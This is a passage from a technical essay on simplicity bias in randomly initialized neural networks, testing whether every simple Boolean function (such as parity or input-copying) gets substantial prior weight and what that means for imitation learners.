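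The matrix resembles a layer of a neural network, but it is part of the map. In a parameter-function map, the random weights are the input, and the map consists only of the architecture and the initial distribution, which a few lines of code can specify. The seven-input network also has about 2^64,000 weight settings and can express at most 2^128 functions. An ordinary network easily meets both conditions, a simple map and many more inputs than outputs.

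Even so, the constants matter at this size. The decoder has to simulate a network and tabulate its functions, and the code for this plus a description of the architecture probably takes hundreds of bits. No string of 128 bits has a complexity much above 142. If the constants add up to more than that, the upper bound exceeds 1 for every function and gives no information about the seven-input network. For a network with 20 inputs, whose functions are strings of about a million bits, the constants are negligible compared with the complexity of a typical function.

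The terms K(map), K(n) and c are never negligible for a simple function. If K(x) is less than K(map) + K(n) + c, the proved bound on P(x) exceeds 1, so the theorem allows the function's prior weight to be anything from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore constrains only functions that are complex compared with the map.

### The fitted line

The simplicity-bias bound in the experimental literature, P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b), replaces the complexity with an estimate, K̃(x), and the unknown constants with two fitted numbers, a and b. Dingle and colleagues call this an "ansatz", an assumed form that they test against data. They concede that the unknown constants are hard to control except for very complex outputs, and find it perhaps surprising that the formula works so well for small systems. They conjecture that results proved for large complexities also hold approximately at complexities well outside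 the range of the proof.

Their prediction for the slope a comes from the other end of the scale. They expect the bound to fall to about the average probability, 1/N_O for N_O possible outputs, when K̃ reaches its maximum. With b = 0, this means

a ≈ log2(N_O) / max K̃.

For a seven-input network that can compute every function, the slope *a* would be 128 divided by the largest estimated complexity. In four of the systems studied (RNA folding, a model of circadian rhythms, a trading model, and a model of plant growth), *a* ranged from 0.13 to 0.60. These values don't measure how quickly probability falls with true Kolmogorov complexity, because a Lempel-Ziv estimate for a short string can be much larger than the string's length.

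The default value of b is 0, but Dingle and colleagues usually adjusted it to the data. For the RNA, trading and plant models, they found the most common complexity value among the outputs and used the highest probability at that value to set b, which placed the line along the top of the cloud of points. This is a sensible way to fit an upper bound, but it ignores the points further down, so the line can fit well however many simple outputs fall far below it. They acknowledge that without a lower bound, "simple outputs may also have low probabilities."

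Errors in estimating complexity do not readily explain those outputs, because a compressor that misses a pattern overestimates the complexity. This moves the point to the right, where it may end up above the line. Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022), in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, describe an extreme case in which someone encrypts a simple output with a pseudorandom number, so that most compressors would find it incompressible. A common output encrypted in this way would violate the fitted bound but not the theorem. When a compressor shortens a string substantially, it has found a short description, so a low estimate is good evidence of low complexity. Alaskandarani and Dingle make the same point about simple outputs far below the line, except that a measure with too few distinct values may group together outputs of different complexity.

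A map can also satisfy the upper bound without favouring simple outputs. In *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) studied the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with μx(1 − x). They recorded a 1 when x was at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise, giving strings of 25 bits. When they drew μ at random between 0 and 4, simple strings were common and the data followed the predicted line closely. When they fixed μ at 4, where the behaviour is chaotic, all strings were about equally likely. A probability of 2^(−25) is below the predicted line for every string, so the upper bound holds even though a string of 25 zeros is no more probable than one that looks like coin tosses.

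### A network that cannot learn the demonstrator's rule

The network that always outputs 0 satisfies claim A but not claim B. A slightly more flexible network might compute either the constant function 0 or the constant function 1, each with probability 1/2. The fitted bound holds for this network with, for example, a = 1/7 and b = 0, because K̃ is 7 for both constant functions and every other function has probability 0.

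If the demonstrator always copies the last of the seven inputs, a learner with this prior incurs infinite log loss as soon as she gives two different answers, because it assigns probability 0 to the answers differing. The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues has no guarantee either, because the guarantee requires a positive α smaller than the demonstrator's prior weight, which is 0 here.

This network arguably breaks the condition that there be many outputs, but we can repair that by starting with an ordinary seven-input network and disconnecting only its last input. There are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, functions of the other six inputs. The map is still nonlinear, it still has far more settings than functions, and its description is only a few words longer. Everything that supports the upper bound for the ordinary network also supports it for this one. But every function that depends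 on the last input, including the one that copies it, still has a prior weight of zero.

A plot of randomly sampled functions wouldn't reveal the problem. It would show a sloping line with the common, simple functions near its upper end and many rarer functions below it. A function that never appears in the sample has no point on the plot. Even someone looking for that function couldn't tell from the sample alone whether its probability was zero or merely too small to observe.

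Nobody would disconnect an input on purpose, but a standard architecture can have the same kind of gap. A perceptron computes one weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, tested one with seven inputs and found the usual simplicity bias. Yet no perceptron can compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A demonstrator who followed that rule would have zero weight under the perceptron's prior, even though the rule takes only a few words to state. (The same paper derives a lower bound on P(x), but it depends on the complexity of the weights as well as that of the function.)

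Adding hidden layers lets the network compute more functions, and a large enough network can compute every Boolean function of its inputs. Each of these functions then has a prior weight above zero, at least if the network's weights are precise enough and every setting of them has some chance of occurring, but this doesn't ensure that each simple function has a large prior weight.

### A counting argument for every network

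No computable family of networks, however large, can satisfy claim B for all n if K is true Kolmogorov complexity. For every n, there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs, and their probabilities add up to 1, so at least one function has probability at most 2^(−2^n), its probability under a uniform prior. Let g_n be the first such function in a fixed order, for example the order of their strings read as binary numbers.

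This definition is a short description of g_n. Given the map and n, a program can tabulate P for all the functions of n inputs, as in the proof of the upper bound, and then go down the list until it reaches g_n. The same program works for every n, so K(g_n | map, n) is at most some constant k independent of n.

Suppose now that a lower bound P(x) ≥ 2^(−βK(x | map, n)−c) held for every function and every n. Applied to g_n, it would give

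2^(−2^n) ≥ P(g_n) ≥ 2^(−βk−c),

and therefore 2^n ≤ βk + c. The left-hand side grows without limit and the right-hand side is fixed, so the supposed bound must fail once n is large enough. A larger β or c only postpones the failure. Replacing βK with K^2 or any other function of K wouldn't help either, since a function of a constant is still a constant.

Plain K(x) leads to the same conclusion. The description of g_n must then include the map and n, and Gács notes that n can be described in at most 2 log2 n bits plus a constant. So K(g_n) grows no faster than 2 log2 n, while log2(1/P(g_n)) is at least 2^n, and no choice of β and c closes that gap for all n.

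If the weights are continuous, a program may be unable to decide whether a probability is exactly equal to the threshold. It can instead calculate every function's probability more and more accurately until it finds a function whose probability is definitely below 2 × 2^(−2^n). Such a function always exists, and the change loosens the bound by only one bit.

The exact equation for log loss implies that a learner using the network's prior loses at least 2^n bits in total when the demonstrator computes g_n. With 20 inputs, that is at least 1,048,576 bits, which is no better than tossing a coin for each answer. A learner whose prior weights were 2^(−K(x)) would lose at most K(g_20) bits, which is less than 9 bits plus a constant that doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

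This argument does not apply to the universal machine because P_U is not computable. A program tabulating it would wait forever for some computations to finish. For the same reason, no one can use P_U as an actual prior without approximating it. Levin's doctoral thesis, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), already contains a closely related result. It constructs a universal measure whose values a program can approach from below, but notes that the class of computable measures has no universal member.

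The counting argument therefore applies to any prior that a program can calculate, not just to those of neural networks. It rules out a guarantee that covers all functions with short descriptions, but not guarantees for a smaller class. For example, the travel agent's 531,441 candidate policies can each have a prior weight of 1/531,441, because the programmers listed them all in advance.

### What the counting argument leaves open

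The function g_n has a short description, but finding it from that description takes an enormous amount of computation. For seven inputs, the program described above would have to try about 2^64,000 settings of the weights. A cleverer method might find a function with such a low probability faster, but the counting argument doesn't provide such a method.

This matters because complexity can be measured in other ways. Gács defines a time-restricted version that counts only descriptions from which the machine produces its output within t steps. If t is reasonably small, the program that searches for g_n no longer qualifies, and g_n may have no description much shorter than its table of outputs. Another version, Levin complexity, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. By that measure, the search for g_7 comes to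 more than 64,000 bits, whereas a program that contains the table comes to about 142 bits, plus a constant and a small amount for the time taken to print it. The counting argument doesn't rule out that g_7 is complex by this measure, in which case its low probability would be what claim B predicts.

A lower bound such as P(x) ≥ 2^(−βK_t(x)−c), where K_t(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x within t steps, could therefore still hold for a suitable family of networks. It would fail for the network with the disconnected input, because copying an input is quick as well as simple. Any proof would thus need to use facts about the architecture that the proof of the upper bound ignores. Alaskandarani and Dingle similarly note that, for some suitable computable estimate of complexity K̃, one can construct a map that gives each output x a probability of 2^(−K̃(x)), so every output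 lies exactly on the line.

An imitation learner would lose very little by giving up on functions that take an astronomical time to compute. A human demonstrator chooses each action with limited computation and, like a computer, could not carry out the search for g_7. A lower bound in terms of time-restricted complexity would therefore be enough for her policy, provided t was large enough to cover the computation she uses to decide.

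## The view that many simple functions get almost no weight

A defender of claim B could reasonably set aside the counting argument's function g_n, because finding it takes so much computation. But random networks also almost never compute some functions that need only one line of code and a few steps, and these exceptions are harder to dismiss.

### What a single perceptron cannot do

The proof that no perceptron can compute exclusive-or (XOR) is short. Suppose that a perceptron has weights w1 and w2 and outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its two inputs, plus a threshold term b, is above zero. To compute XOR, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

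- The input 00 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- The input 10 must give 1, so w1 + b > 0.
- The input 01 must give 1, so w2 + b > 0.
- The input 11 must give 0, so w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Subtracting the fourth leaves b > 0, which contradicts the first. XOR therefore has a prior weight of exactly zero, whatever distribution the weights come from. Adding inputs doesn't change this, because setting them to 0 gives the same four conditions.

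The perceptron also gives very unequal prior weights to simple functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves an exact result for a perceptron with no threshold term whose weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero. The number of inputs that it maps to 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. With seven input bits, each number from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only the constant function 0 maps no inputs to 1, so its prior weight is 1/128. The constant function 1 has a prior weight of zero, because the all-zeros input always gives a total of 0 and so an output of 0. The Lempel-Ziv estimate is 7 for both constants, and it's hard to think of a sensible complexity measure that would separate them by much.

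Copying the last input falls in between. The other six weights must all be negative, so that they never produce a 1 on their own, and the last weight must be positive and larger than the other six combined. All seven signs are right with probability 1/128. If each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, the last one is large enough with probability 1/7!, or 1/5,040. The prior weight of the copying function is therefore 1/645,120. With n inputs it is 1/(2^n·n!), although "copy the last input" is the same short instruction for every n.

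The zeros arise because the perceptron is a limited network, and hidden layers remove them. The same paper proves that a network with l hidden layers can compute every Boolean function of n inputs if each layer has n + 2^(n−1)/l + 1 units. For seven inputs and two layers, that is 40 units per layer, the size of the network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled. The theorem does not establish how much weight XOR has in that network.

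### Parity in wide random networks

Parity extends XOR to n inputs. It is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, so a program can compute it just by counting them. Changing any single input changes the output, and random networks rarely behave like that.

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2019) analyses random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the outputs before the final threshold follow a joint normal distribution and inputs that differ in only a few bits get almost the same value. With ReLU units and large n, flipping one bit typically changes the output by at most about 2/√n times its usual size. If successive changes were independent, h flips would change it by about 2√(h/n) times that size, so reversing the sign would take about n/4 flips. This argument is heuristic, but the paper proves that the average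 number of random flips needed to reverse the sign grows in proportion to n, and its simulations put the average near n/3. For a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, the average is two.

Someone who chooses which bits to flip can change the classification with fewer flips. De Palma and colleagues prove that, for large n, the nearest string with a different classification is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits away, which is about 13 bits when n is 10,000. For parity the distance is always 1, and they conclude that parity has a probability "exponentially small in n". They add that functions this insensitive to their inputs are all simple, but that not all simple functions are likely to appear. interstice drew the same distinction between claims A and B.

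These theorems concern averages for long inputs. With seven inputs, the formula gives a distance of 0.76, which is below the smallest possible distance of 1, so we can't use it for the seven-input network. An average distance also doesn't bound the probability of one particular function. But a short direct argument gives such a bound for every n, still in the infinite-width limit.

De Palma and colleagues write each input as +1 or −1. Any assignment of numbers to the 2^n input strings is a weighted sum of 2^n patterns, one for each subset of the inputs. A subset's pattern is +1 on strings where an even number of the subset's inputs are −1, and −1 on all other strings. The pattern's coefficient in the sum is the average, over all strings, of the assigned number times the pattern's value. If a network computes parity, its output before the threshold has either the same sign as the full set's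 pattern on every string or the opposite sign on every string. The size of the full set's coefficient is then the average size of the output. No other coefficient can be larger in size, because some of the terms in its average cancel.

In the infinite-width limit, the coefficients are independent normal variables centred on zero. The full set's coefficient varies no more than that of any subset whose size differs from n by an even number. There are 2^(n−1) such subsets, counting the full set itself, so the full set has the largest coefficient among them with probability at most 2^(−(n−1)). The coefficient must also have the right sign, which halves the probability. Therefore

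P(parity) ≤ 2^(−n).

With 20 inputs, that is less than one in a million. The true probability is probably much smaller, since the argument uses only one of the many conditions that must hold. The shortest program for parity, however, grows only as fast as the description of n. As with g_n, no choice of β and c makes claim B true for all n.

Unlike g_n, parity is quick to compute. The counting argument left open a lower bound that considers only programs finishing within t steps. For sufficiently wide networks of this kind, parity rules out such a bound if t allows enough time to count the 1s in every string. It doesn't rule out a bound based on Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to program length. Printing a table of 2^n outputs takes at least 2^n steps, so parity's Levin complexity is at least n bits, and the bound would be consistent with a probability of 2^(−n).

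### Low weight and difficult training

Parity is also a standard example of a function that is hard for networks to learn. But a function's weight at initialization is different from the difficulty of reaching it by gradient descent, so parity being hard to learn is not by itself further evidence of its low prior weight.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained fully connected networks and small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on parities of a hidden half of the input bits. With 20 bits, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten that matter. A Bayesian learner that split all its prior weight equally among these parities would make at most 17 mistakes before settling on the right one. Paren's networks trained on thousands of examples, in some runs hundreds of thousands, and still did worse as the number of bits grew.

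For a fixed number of training steps, the transformer was sometimes less accurate when trained on a larger set of distinct examples. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when Paren allowed more steps for larger sets. With the large sets, accuracy was low even on the training examples. A small prior weight can't explain this, because a learner that draws random network weights until they fit the data gets every training example right by construction, however improbable the target function is. Such a learner can make errors only on new examples. Paren attributes the effect to slow optimisation.

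Much of the other recent work that Paren surveys is also about training. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that networks with one hidden layer fail on fixed parities, with guarantees exponential in the number of relevant bits. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) showed that a single attention head, the component of a transformer that compares positions in the input, can efficiently find the relevant bits where a comparable fully connected network cannot. Peters and colleagues (2026) found a simplicity bias in transformers so strong that one can construct noisy data sets from which they fail to learn. As Paren describes them, these results concern what networks can learn from data, not how often random weights compute parity. Success in training wouldn't show that parity's prior weight is large either, because gradient descent may reach functions that random sampling would practically never find.

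Joar Skalse is optimistic about claim B, but he accepts that some simple functions have small volumes. His two counterexamples are the identity function on bit strings, which returns its input unchanged, and palindrome recognition, which checks whether a string reads the same in both directions. He infers that their volumes are small from the fact that trained networks fail to generalize on them.

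This inference is sound for a Bayesian learner. Each mistake adds at least one bit of loss, so a learner that makes 100 mistakes on the way to f must have started with P(f) at or below 2^(−100). For a network trained by gradient descent, the inference also needs the premise that training reaches functions about as often as Bayesian updating would. The comparison that Skalse co-authored supports this premise for some networks and tasks, but assuming it for the functions on which training goes wrong would be risky.

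Only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits are palindromes, so a network that always answers "no" is right 99.9% of the time. A random training set of a few hundred strings will probably contain no palindromes. If the network then answers "no" to everything, we can infer, as expected, that the constant function has more weight than palindrome recognition, but we learn little about how small the weight of palindrome recognition is.

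We can calculate the identity function's volume for a small network made of seven of the perceptrons described above, each with its own seven random weights and one output bit. To compute the identity function, each perceptron must copy a different input. Each does so with probability 1/645,120, so all seven do with probability of about 2^(−135). The same network outputs seven zeros for every input with probability 2^(−49). Both probabilities are small because all seven perceptrons must get suitable weights separately. If instead each output depended only on the corresponding input, and all seven shared a single random weight, the network would compute the identity function whenever that weight was positive, which is half the time. Skalse's claim is therefore right for the first architecture but would be wrong for the second.

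### Simple outputs far below the line

The examples so far are individual functions that someone picked out by hand. Alaskandarani and Dingle looked at how common such cases are across whole sets of outputs, using data from four input-output maps. None of them is a neural network, but they all show the same simplicity bias:

- a finite state transducer, which is a machine with a small fixed memory that reads one string and writes another;
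- economic time series from the World Bank, converted into strings of 16 bits;
- the folded shapes that a program predicts for random RNA sequences;
- the ups and downs of polynomial curves with random coefficients.

When they plotted probability against estimated complexity, the points formed a triangle in all four cases. Some points lie along the simplicity-bias bound and many others lie far below it, with the widest spread at the simple end. They report the same triangle in essentially every map studied for simplicity bias, including neural networks. The one clear exception they know of is a small system of tile shapes with a different complexity measure.

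They also tested how well complexity predicts probability. They drew two outputs at random, predicted that the one with the lower estimated complexity would be more probable, and tossed a coin if the estimates were equal. They did this for 10,000 pairs in two ways, first selecting outputs according to their probability under the map, then giving every output in the data set the same chance.

| Map | Correct, probability-weighted pairs | Correct, uniformly chosen pairs |
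|---|---|---|
| Finite state transducer | 79% | 63% |
| Time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA shapes | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50%. The transducer's 63% is the most reliable figure in the last column, because only that map had been sampled thoroughly. In the other three maps, many of the rarest outputs never appeared, so they could not be drawn. Alaskandarani and Dingle warn that the figures are somewhat too high.

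They attribute the shortfall from 100% to simple outputs with low probability, but ties in complexity must also contribute. Ties are frequent because there are only a few distinct complexity values, and complexity can't predict which of two tied outputs is more probable. This would be true even if both claims held for these maps and probability followed complexity to within a constant factor. The drop from 79% to 63% is better evidence, because it means that complexity is a much poorer guide to probability across all outputs than across those the transducer usually produces. A demonstrator's policy doesn't come from the network's own distribution, so the higher figure may not apply to it.

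In a second analysis, which comes closer to claim B, Alaskandarani and Dingle ranked the outputs at each complexity value from most to least probable. In nearly every case, the probabilities fell to the lowest value found anywhere in the map. In the transducer, the least probable outputs at every complexity level from 14 to 46 had probabilities of about 10^(−8). Knowing that an output belonged to the simplest group would therefore have given no better lower bound on its probability than knowing nothing about it. In the partly sampled maps, some of this may be an artefact, since an output that appears once in a million draws gets an estimated probability of one in a million whatever its complexity. They don't claim to know why the minimum is so uniform across complexity values.

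Some of the low probabilities have identifiable causes. In the time series, a 1 marks a value above the series' average and a 0 marks a value below it. Seven 0s followed by a run of 1s describes anything that grows steadily, such as a population. A run of 1s interrupted by a single 0 describes a series that is nearly always above its average, which requires one very low value in the middle. The two strings have the same estimated complexity, but the first is about a thousand times as probable. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in a string also leaves the usual complexity measures unchanged, but it can greatly change how often a map produces the string. In the transducer, for example, strings with more 1s were less probable than others of the same complexity.

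Dingle and colleagues give an example from RNA, whose molecules fold up as some of their units bond to each other. They compare two symmetric shapes for a molecule of 15 units. Both have an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape contains several isolated bonds, which are physically unstable, so only specially ordered sequences fold into it. A factor of 560 is about 9 bits, which would matter little to a plain Bayesian learner. But the query bound for Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator is effectively quartic in the inverse of the prior weight, so it would grow by a factor of about 10^11.

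Sampling error can't account for the RNA pair, because the researchers enumerated all of the sequences of 15 units, about a billion in total. Alaskandarani and Dingle cite this map, along with a fully enumerated model of plant growth, in reply to the suggestion that the triangle would disappear with more samples. Sampling is more likely to hide the effect, because the rarest simple outputs are the most likely to be missed.

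But a missing function is weak evidence against claim B. If a function doesn't appear in 10^8 draws, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3 × 10^(−8), or 2^(−25). For a function with a 20-bit program, that would refute claim B with β = 1 and c = 0. With c = 10, the claim predicts only a probability of at least 2^(−30), which is consistent with the function's absence. Since c is unknown, and K itself depends on the choice of universal machine, no single function can settle whether claim B is true. Parity is a better counterexample than any function missing from a seven-input sample because the discrepancy grows with n and eventually exceeds any constant.

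Compression estimates can also hide such functions. The points in the bottom left corner of the triangle mostly do represent simple functions, because compressors rarely underestimate complexity. But if a network almost never computes some simple function whose outputs look random, its point lands among the complex functions, where low probabilities are expected. The triangle can therefore show that many simple outputs are improbable, but not how many.

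### Simple for a network

One could reply that parity is simple for a computer that can run a loop, but a network with a fixed number of layers has no loops. If we measure complexity by the operations a network does have, parity may be complex, and claim B would then predict its low weight.

Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the most developed version of this reply. It introduces a simplified network with discrete weights, whose architectures correspond one-to-one with Boolean formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is a list of conditions separated by "or", each of which requires particular inputs to be 0 or 1. The formula for XOR is "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1", which mentions inputs four times. Mingard measures a function's complexity by the length of its shortest DNF formula, and shows that this length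 corresponds to the smallest overall size of the weights that can compute the function. The network's prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas, and according to the thesis, only these functions are learnable. Penalising large weights during training strengthens the preference for short formulas.

By this measure, parity is very complex. Each condition in its formula must specify all n inputs, because a condition that omitted one would accept strings of both parities. For seven inputs, the formula needs 64 conditions with seven inputs each, or 448 mentions. Recognizing eight-bit palindromes takes 16 conditions with eight inputs each, or 128 mentions. The identity function needs a separate formula for each output. Each formula mentions only one input, but there are n of them, so the total grows with n, while the ordinary program does not. All three counterexamples therefore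 look at least somewhat complex.

It is less clear that the measure carries over to ordinary networks. In most of them, the weights of the final layer are as likely to be positive as negative. Reversing the signs of these weights and of the final threshold term swaps every 0 and 1 in the output, so a function and its negation have the same prior weight. However, their DNF formulas can differ greatly in length. An eight-bit string is not a palindrome if any of its four mirrored pairs differs, so a formula for non-palindromes needs eight conditions with two inputs each, or 16 mentions of inputs, compared with 128 for palindromes. A measure suited to an ordinary network would have to give a function and its negation the same value, for example by using the shorter of the two formulas. Palindrome recognition would then be simple again, and if its volume really is small, Skalse's example would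 count against claim B after all. This adjustment makes no difference to parity, whose negation needs an equally long formula.

Which functions are simple for a network also depends on how its weights are initialized. Widening the spread of the random weights weakens the simplicity bias in tanh networks and takes a network from what Mingard's thesis calls an "ordered" regime to a "chaotic" one. De Palma and colleagues also note that, for some variances, a tanh network's sensitivity to small changes in the input grows exponentially with its depth, which brings differently classified strings much closer together.

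An infinitely deep chaotic tanh network removes the particular handicap of functions like parity, but mostly by weakening the preference for anything else. Mingard's thesis includes the result that such a network has a uniform prior. With seven inputs, parity and the constant function 0 would each have a weight of 2^(−128). Adding ReLU layers has the opposite effect. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves, for infinite width, that each added layer strengthens the bias towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer. Functions that output as many 1s as 0s, which include parity and copying, lose weight as a group.

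### Defining the problem away

If we can choose the complexity measure to suit the network, we can make claim B true of any network. This follows from Sterkenburg's observation that every predictor favours whatever is short under some description scheme. For a network, the codewords from the proof of the upper bound form such a scheme, using about log2(1/P(f)) bits for each function. If we ignore the rounding and define the complexity C(f) as log2(1/P(f)), then P(f) = 2^(−C(f)), and claims A and B both hold exactly, by definition.

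For the seven-input perceptron with uniform weights and no threshold term, this measure assigns 7 bits of complexity to the constant function 0, about 19.3 bits to the function that copies the last input, and infinite complexity to XOR and the constant function 1. We know these values only because we had already worked out the prior weights, and they add nothing to what we know about learning. C(f) is a Bayesian learner's total log loss on f, so a guarantee that the learner will do well on functions with low C only guarantees that it will do well where its loss is low. A uniform prior satisfies the same lower bound, with a complexity of 128 bits for every function.

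Sterkenburg raises the point against attempts to treat trained networks as approximations to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. He argues that for any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine that makes the method count as a finite approximation to the predictor based on that machine. The machine only has to be set up so that the method is the only program it runs within the limits of the approximation. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, extend the criticism to explanations of why deep learning generalizes. They know of no theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity to good predictions on new data, and they count the choice of language as part of the learner's assumptions. Some bounds apply to individual trained networks, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the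 chosen prior, which is itself an assumption about the problem.

DNF length should not be dismissed so quickly, because anyone can work it out for a given function without knowing the network's prior. The claim that every function with a short DNF formula has a large weight could therefore turn out to be false, and it is worth knowing if it is true. But even then, it would not be a reason to expect that a particular demonstrator's policy has a short formula.

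A clerk might receive records of 20 bits and reject those with an odd number of 1s, a common check for copying errors. Her rule fits in one sentence, but its shortest DNF formula has 524,288 conditions, each specifying all 20 inputs. In an infinitely wide random network, the rule has a prior weight of at most 2^(−20). Programmers who knew about the check could choose an architecture that suits it, such as one that reads the bits in turn and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, but if they knew her policy that well, they would have little need to imitate her.

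Alaskandarani and Dingle ask the general version of this question. If no simple function had low probability in either nature or neural networks, the functions common in one would automatically be common in the other. But both apparently produce some simple functions with low probability, so the overlap has to be established case by case. Where it is missing, the usual explanation of why networks generalize is weaker. Networks succeed on many real tasks, which suggests that the overlap is often large, but this success doesn't measure the prior weight of any particular policy, including the clerk's.

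## The view that the gap is harmless because typical functions lie near the bound

On this view, the clerk's parity check may be an unusual rule, and doing badly on a few odd functions does little harm if a learner's demonstrators almost never follow them. Claim B then doesn't have to hold for every simple function, as long as functions far below the simplicity-bias bound rarely come up. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, the paper that tested the seven-input perceptron, Dingle and colleagues proved that such functions rarely come up in randomly initialized networks.

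### A lower bound that depends on the weights

The theorem comes from a way of describing a network's weights. Suppose that each setting of the weights takes m bits to write down and that all 2^m settings are equally likely. If N of them make the network compute the function x, then P(x) = N/2^m. To describe one of these settings, p, we can start by describing x, which takes K(x | map) bits if the map and m are already available. A program can then run through all the settings in order and list the ones that give x. We only have to add p's position in that list, which takes about log2 N bits. Therefore

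K(p | map) ≤ K(x | map) + log2 N + c.

Because log2 N equals m − log2(1/P(x)), we can rearrange this as

P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x | map) − [m − K(p | map)] − c).

The bracketed term is p's randomness deficit, the number of bits by which its complexity falls short of its length. The inequality holds for every setting of the weights that gives x, so the most complex setting gives the best bound. If even one such setting has almost no pattern, the deficit is close to zero and P(x) is at least about 2^(−K(x | map)), as in claim B.

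For example, the perceptron in the paper has seven weights and a threshold term of 3 bits each, so m is 24. If 2^12 of its settings give a function that takes 5 bits to describe, the function's probability is 2^(−12). Ignoring the constant, this is 7 bits below the upper bound of 2^(−5), and each of those settings can be described in 5 + 12 = 17 bits, which is 7 bits fewer than its length.

This bound is hard to apply to a demonstrator. The programmers would need a network that computes her policy and a guarantee that the network's weights are complex. Compression can't provide that guarantee, because a compressor that misses a pattern in the weights overestimates their complexity, which makes the lower bound on P(x) too high.

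Weights from training are especially unhelpful. An ordinary training run is a program that starts from a short random seed, so the program, the data and the seed are enough to reproduce the final weights exactly. For the seven-input network with about 64,000 bits of weights, these three might fit into 10,000 bits. The deficit would then be at least 54,000 bits, and the bound would be useless. Another setting of the weights that computes the same function might have a much smaller deficit, but the programmers would have to find it and somehow establish its complexity.

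### How much probability lies far below the bound

The same inequality is much more useful when applied to all functions together. If a function's probability is at least Δ bits below 2^(−K(x | map)), then every setting that produces it has a randomness deficit of at least Δ, up to the constant. A setting with a deficit of at least Δ has a program of at most m − Δ bits. There are fewer than 2^(m−Δ+1) such programs, so these settings make up a fraction below 2^(−Δ+1) of all 2^m settings. The functions at least Δ bits below the bound therefore have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1).

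The supplement to the paper gives a shorter proof. The probability of each of these functions is at most 2^(−Δ) times its upper bound. By Kraft's inequality, the upper bounds for all functions sum to at most a constant, so the combined probability of these functions is at most 2^(−Δ) times that constant. Dingle and colleagues measured the constant for their maps, using the approximate upper bound, and typically found values of around 10 or 100.

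With Δ = 20, the formula gives a chance of 2^(−19), or about one in 524,000, that a random network computes a function 20 or more bits below the bound. If the constant is 100 instead, the chance is at most about one in 10,000.

This limits probability, not the number of functions. Dingle and colleagues explicitly allow that many functions may lie far from the bound, although *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, a post by one of Skalse's co-authors, cites the paper for the informal claim that only a limited number can lie beyond a certain distance from it. Suppose there are 2^30 functions, about a billion, with a complexity of 30 bits, and each has a probability of 2^(−50). Their combined probability is 2^(−20), which satisfies the theorem, although every function at that level of complexity is 20 bits below the bound.

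### Tests on three small maps

Testing the lower bound requires estimating the complexity of every input, so Dingle and colleagues chose maps small enough to enumerate. The RNA map discussed earlier, for sequences of 15 units, has only 346 shapes. They ran a transducer with five internal states on all 2^30 input strings of 30 bits. For the perceptron, they tried all 2^24 settings, about 16.8 million. They estimated the complexity of inputs and outputs by Lempel-Ziv compression and fitted only the height of the line, taking its slope from the theory.

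Adding the complexity of the inputs visibly reduced the scatter for the RNA and the transducer, but it helped less with the perceptron, the only neural network of the three. The predictions are also rough. For the two equally complex RNA shapes described earlier, the most complex sequence that folds into the rare shape has an estimated complexity of 8.6 bits, compared with 21.4 bits for the common one. Based on that 12.8-bit difference, the common shape should be about 7,000 times as probable as the rare one, which is more than ten times the true ratio of 560.

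Testing the combined bound doesn't require a full enumeration, because random sampling shows how much probability lies at each distance from the line. Dingle and colleagues checked it on eight maps, including a fully connected network with two hidden layers, and found that the probability fell with distance roughly as predicted. This is good evidence that random networks usually compute functions near the bound.

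### Skalse's case for the network's prior

To get from random networks to useful ones, Skalse argues that functions which generalize well have large volumes in weight space, and that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, finds functions with probability roughly proportional to their volume. He uses a counting argument to show that something like this must be true. With ten classes, 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, there are 10^60,000 ways to label everything, and 10^10,000 of them fit the training examples perfectly. Nearly all of those do no better than guessing on the test examples. Since a large network can express any of them, something must be biasing it towards the few that do well.

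*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which Skalse wrote with Mingard, Valle Pérez and Louis, provides the main evidence that the prior largely determines which functions training finds. It estimates how often SGD ends at a particular function after fitting the training data, and compares this with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. The two correlate well among the high-probability functions that SGD mostly finds. The paper concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", so it is not the main source of the network's preference for functions that generalize. Sampling random weights until they fit a large training set would take far too long, so the paper estimates the posterior probabilities with an approximation known to be good for very wide networks.

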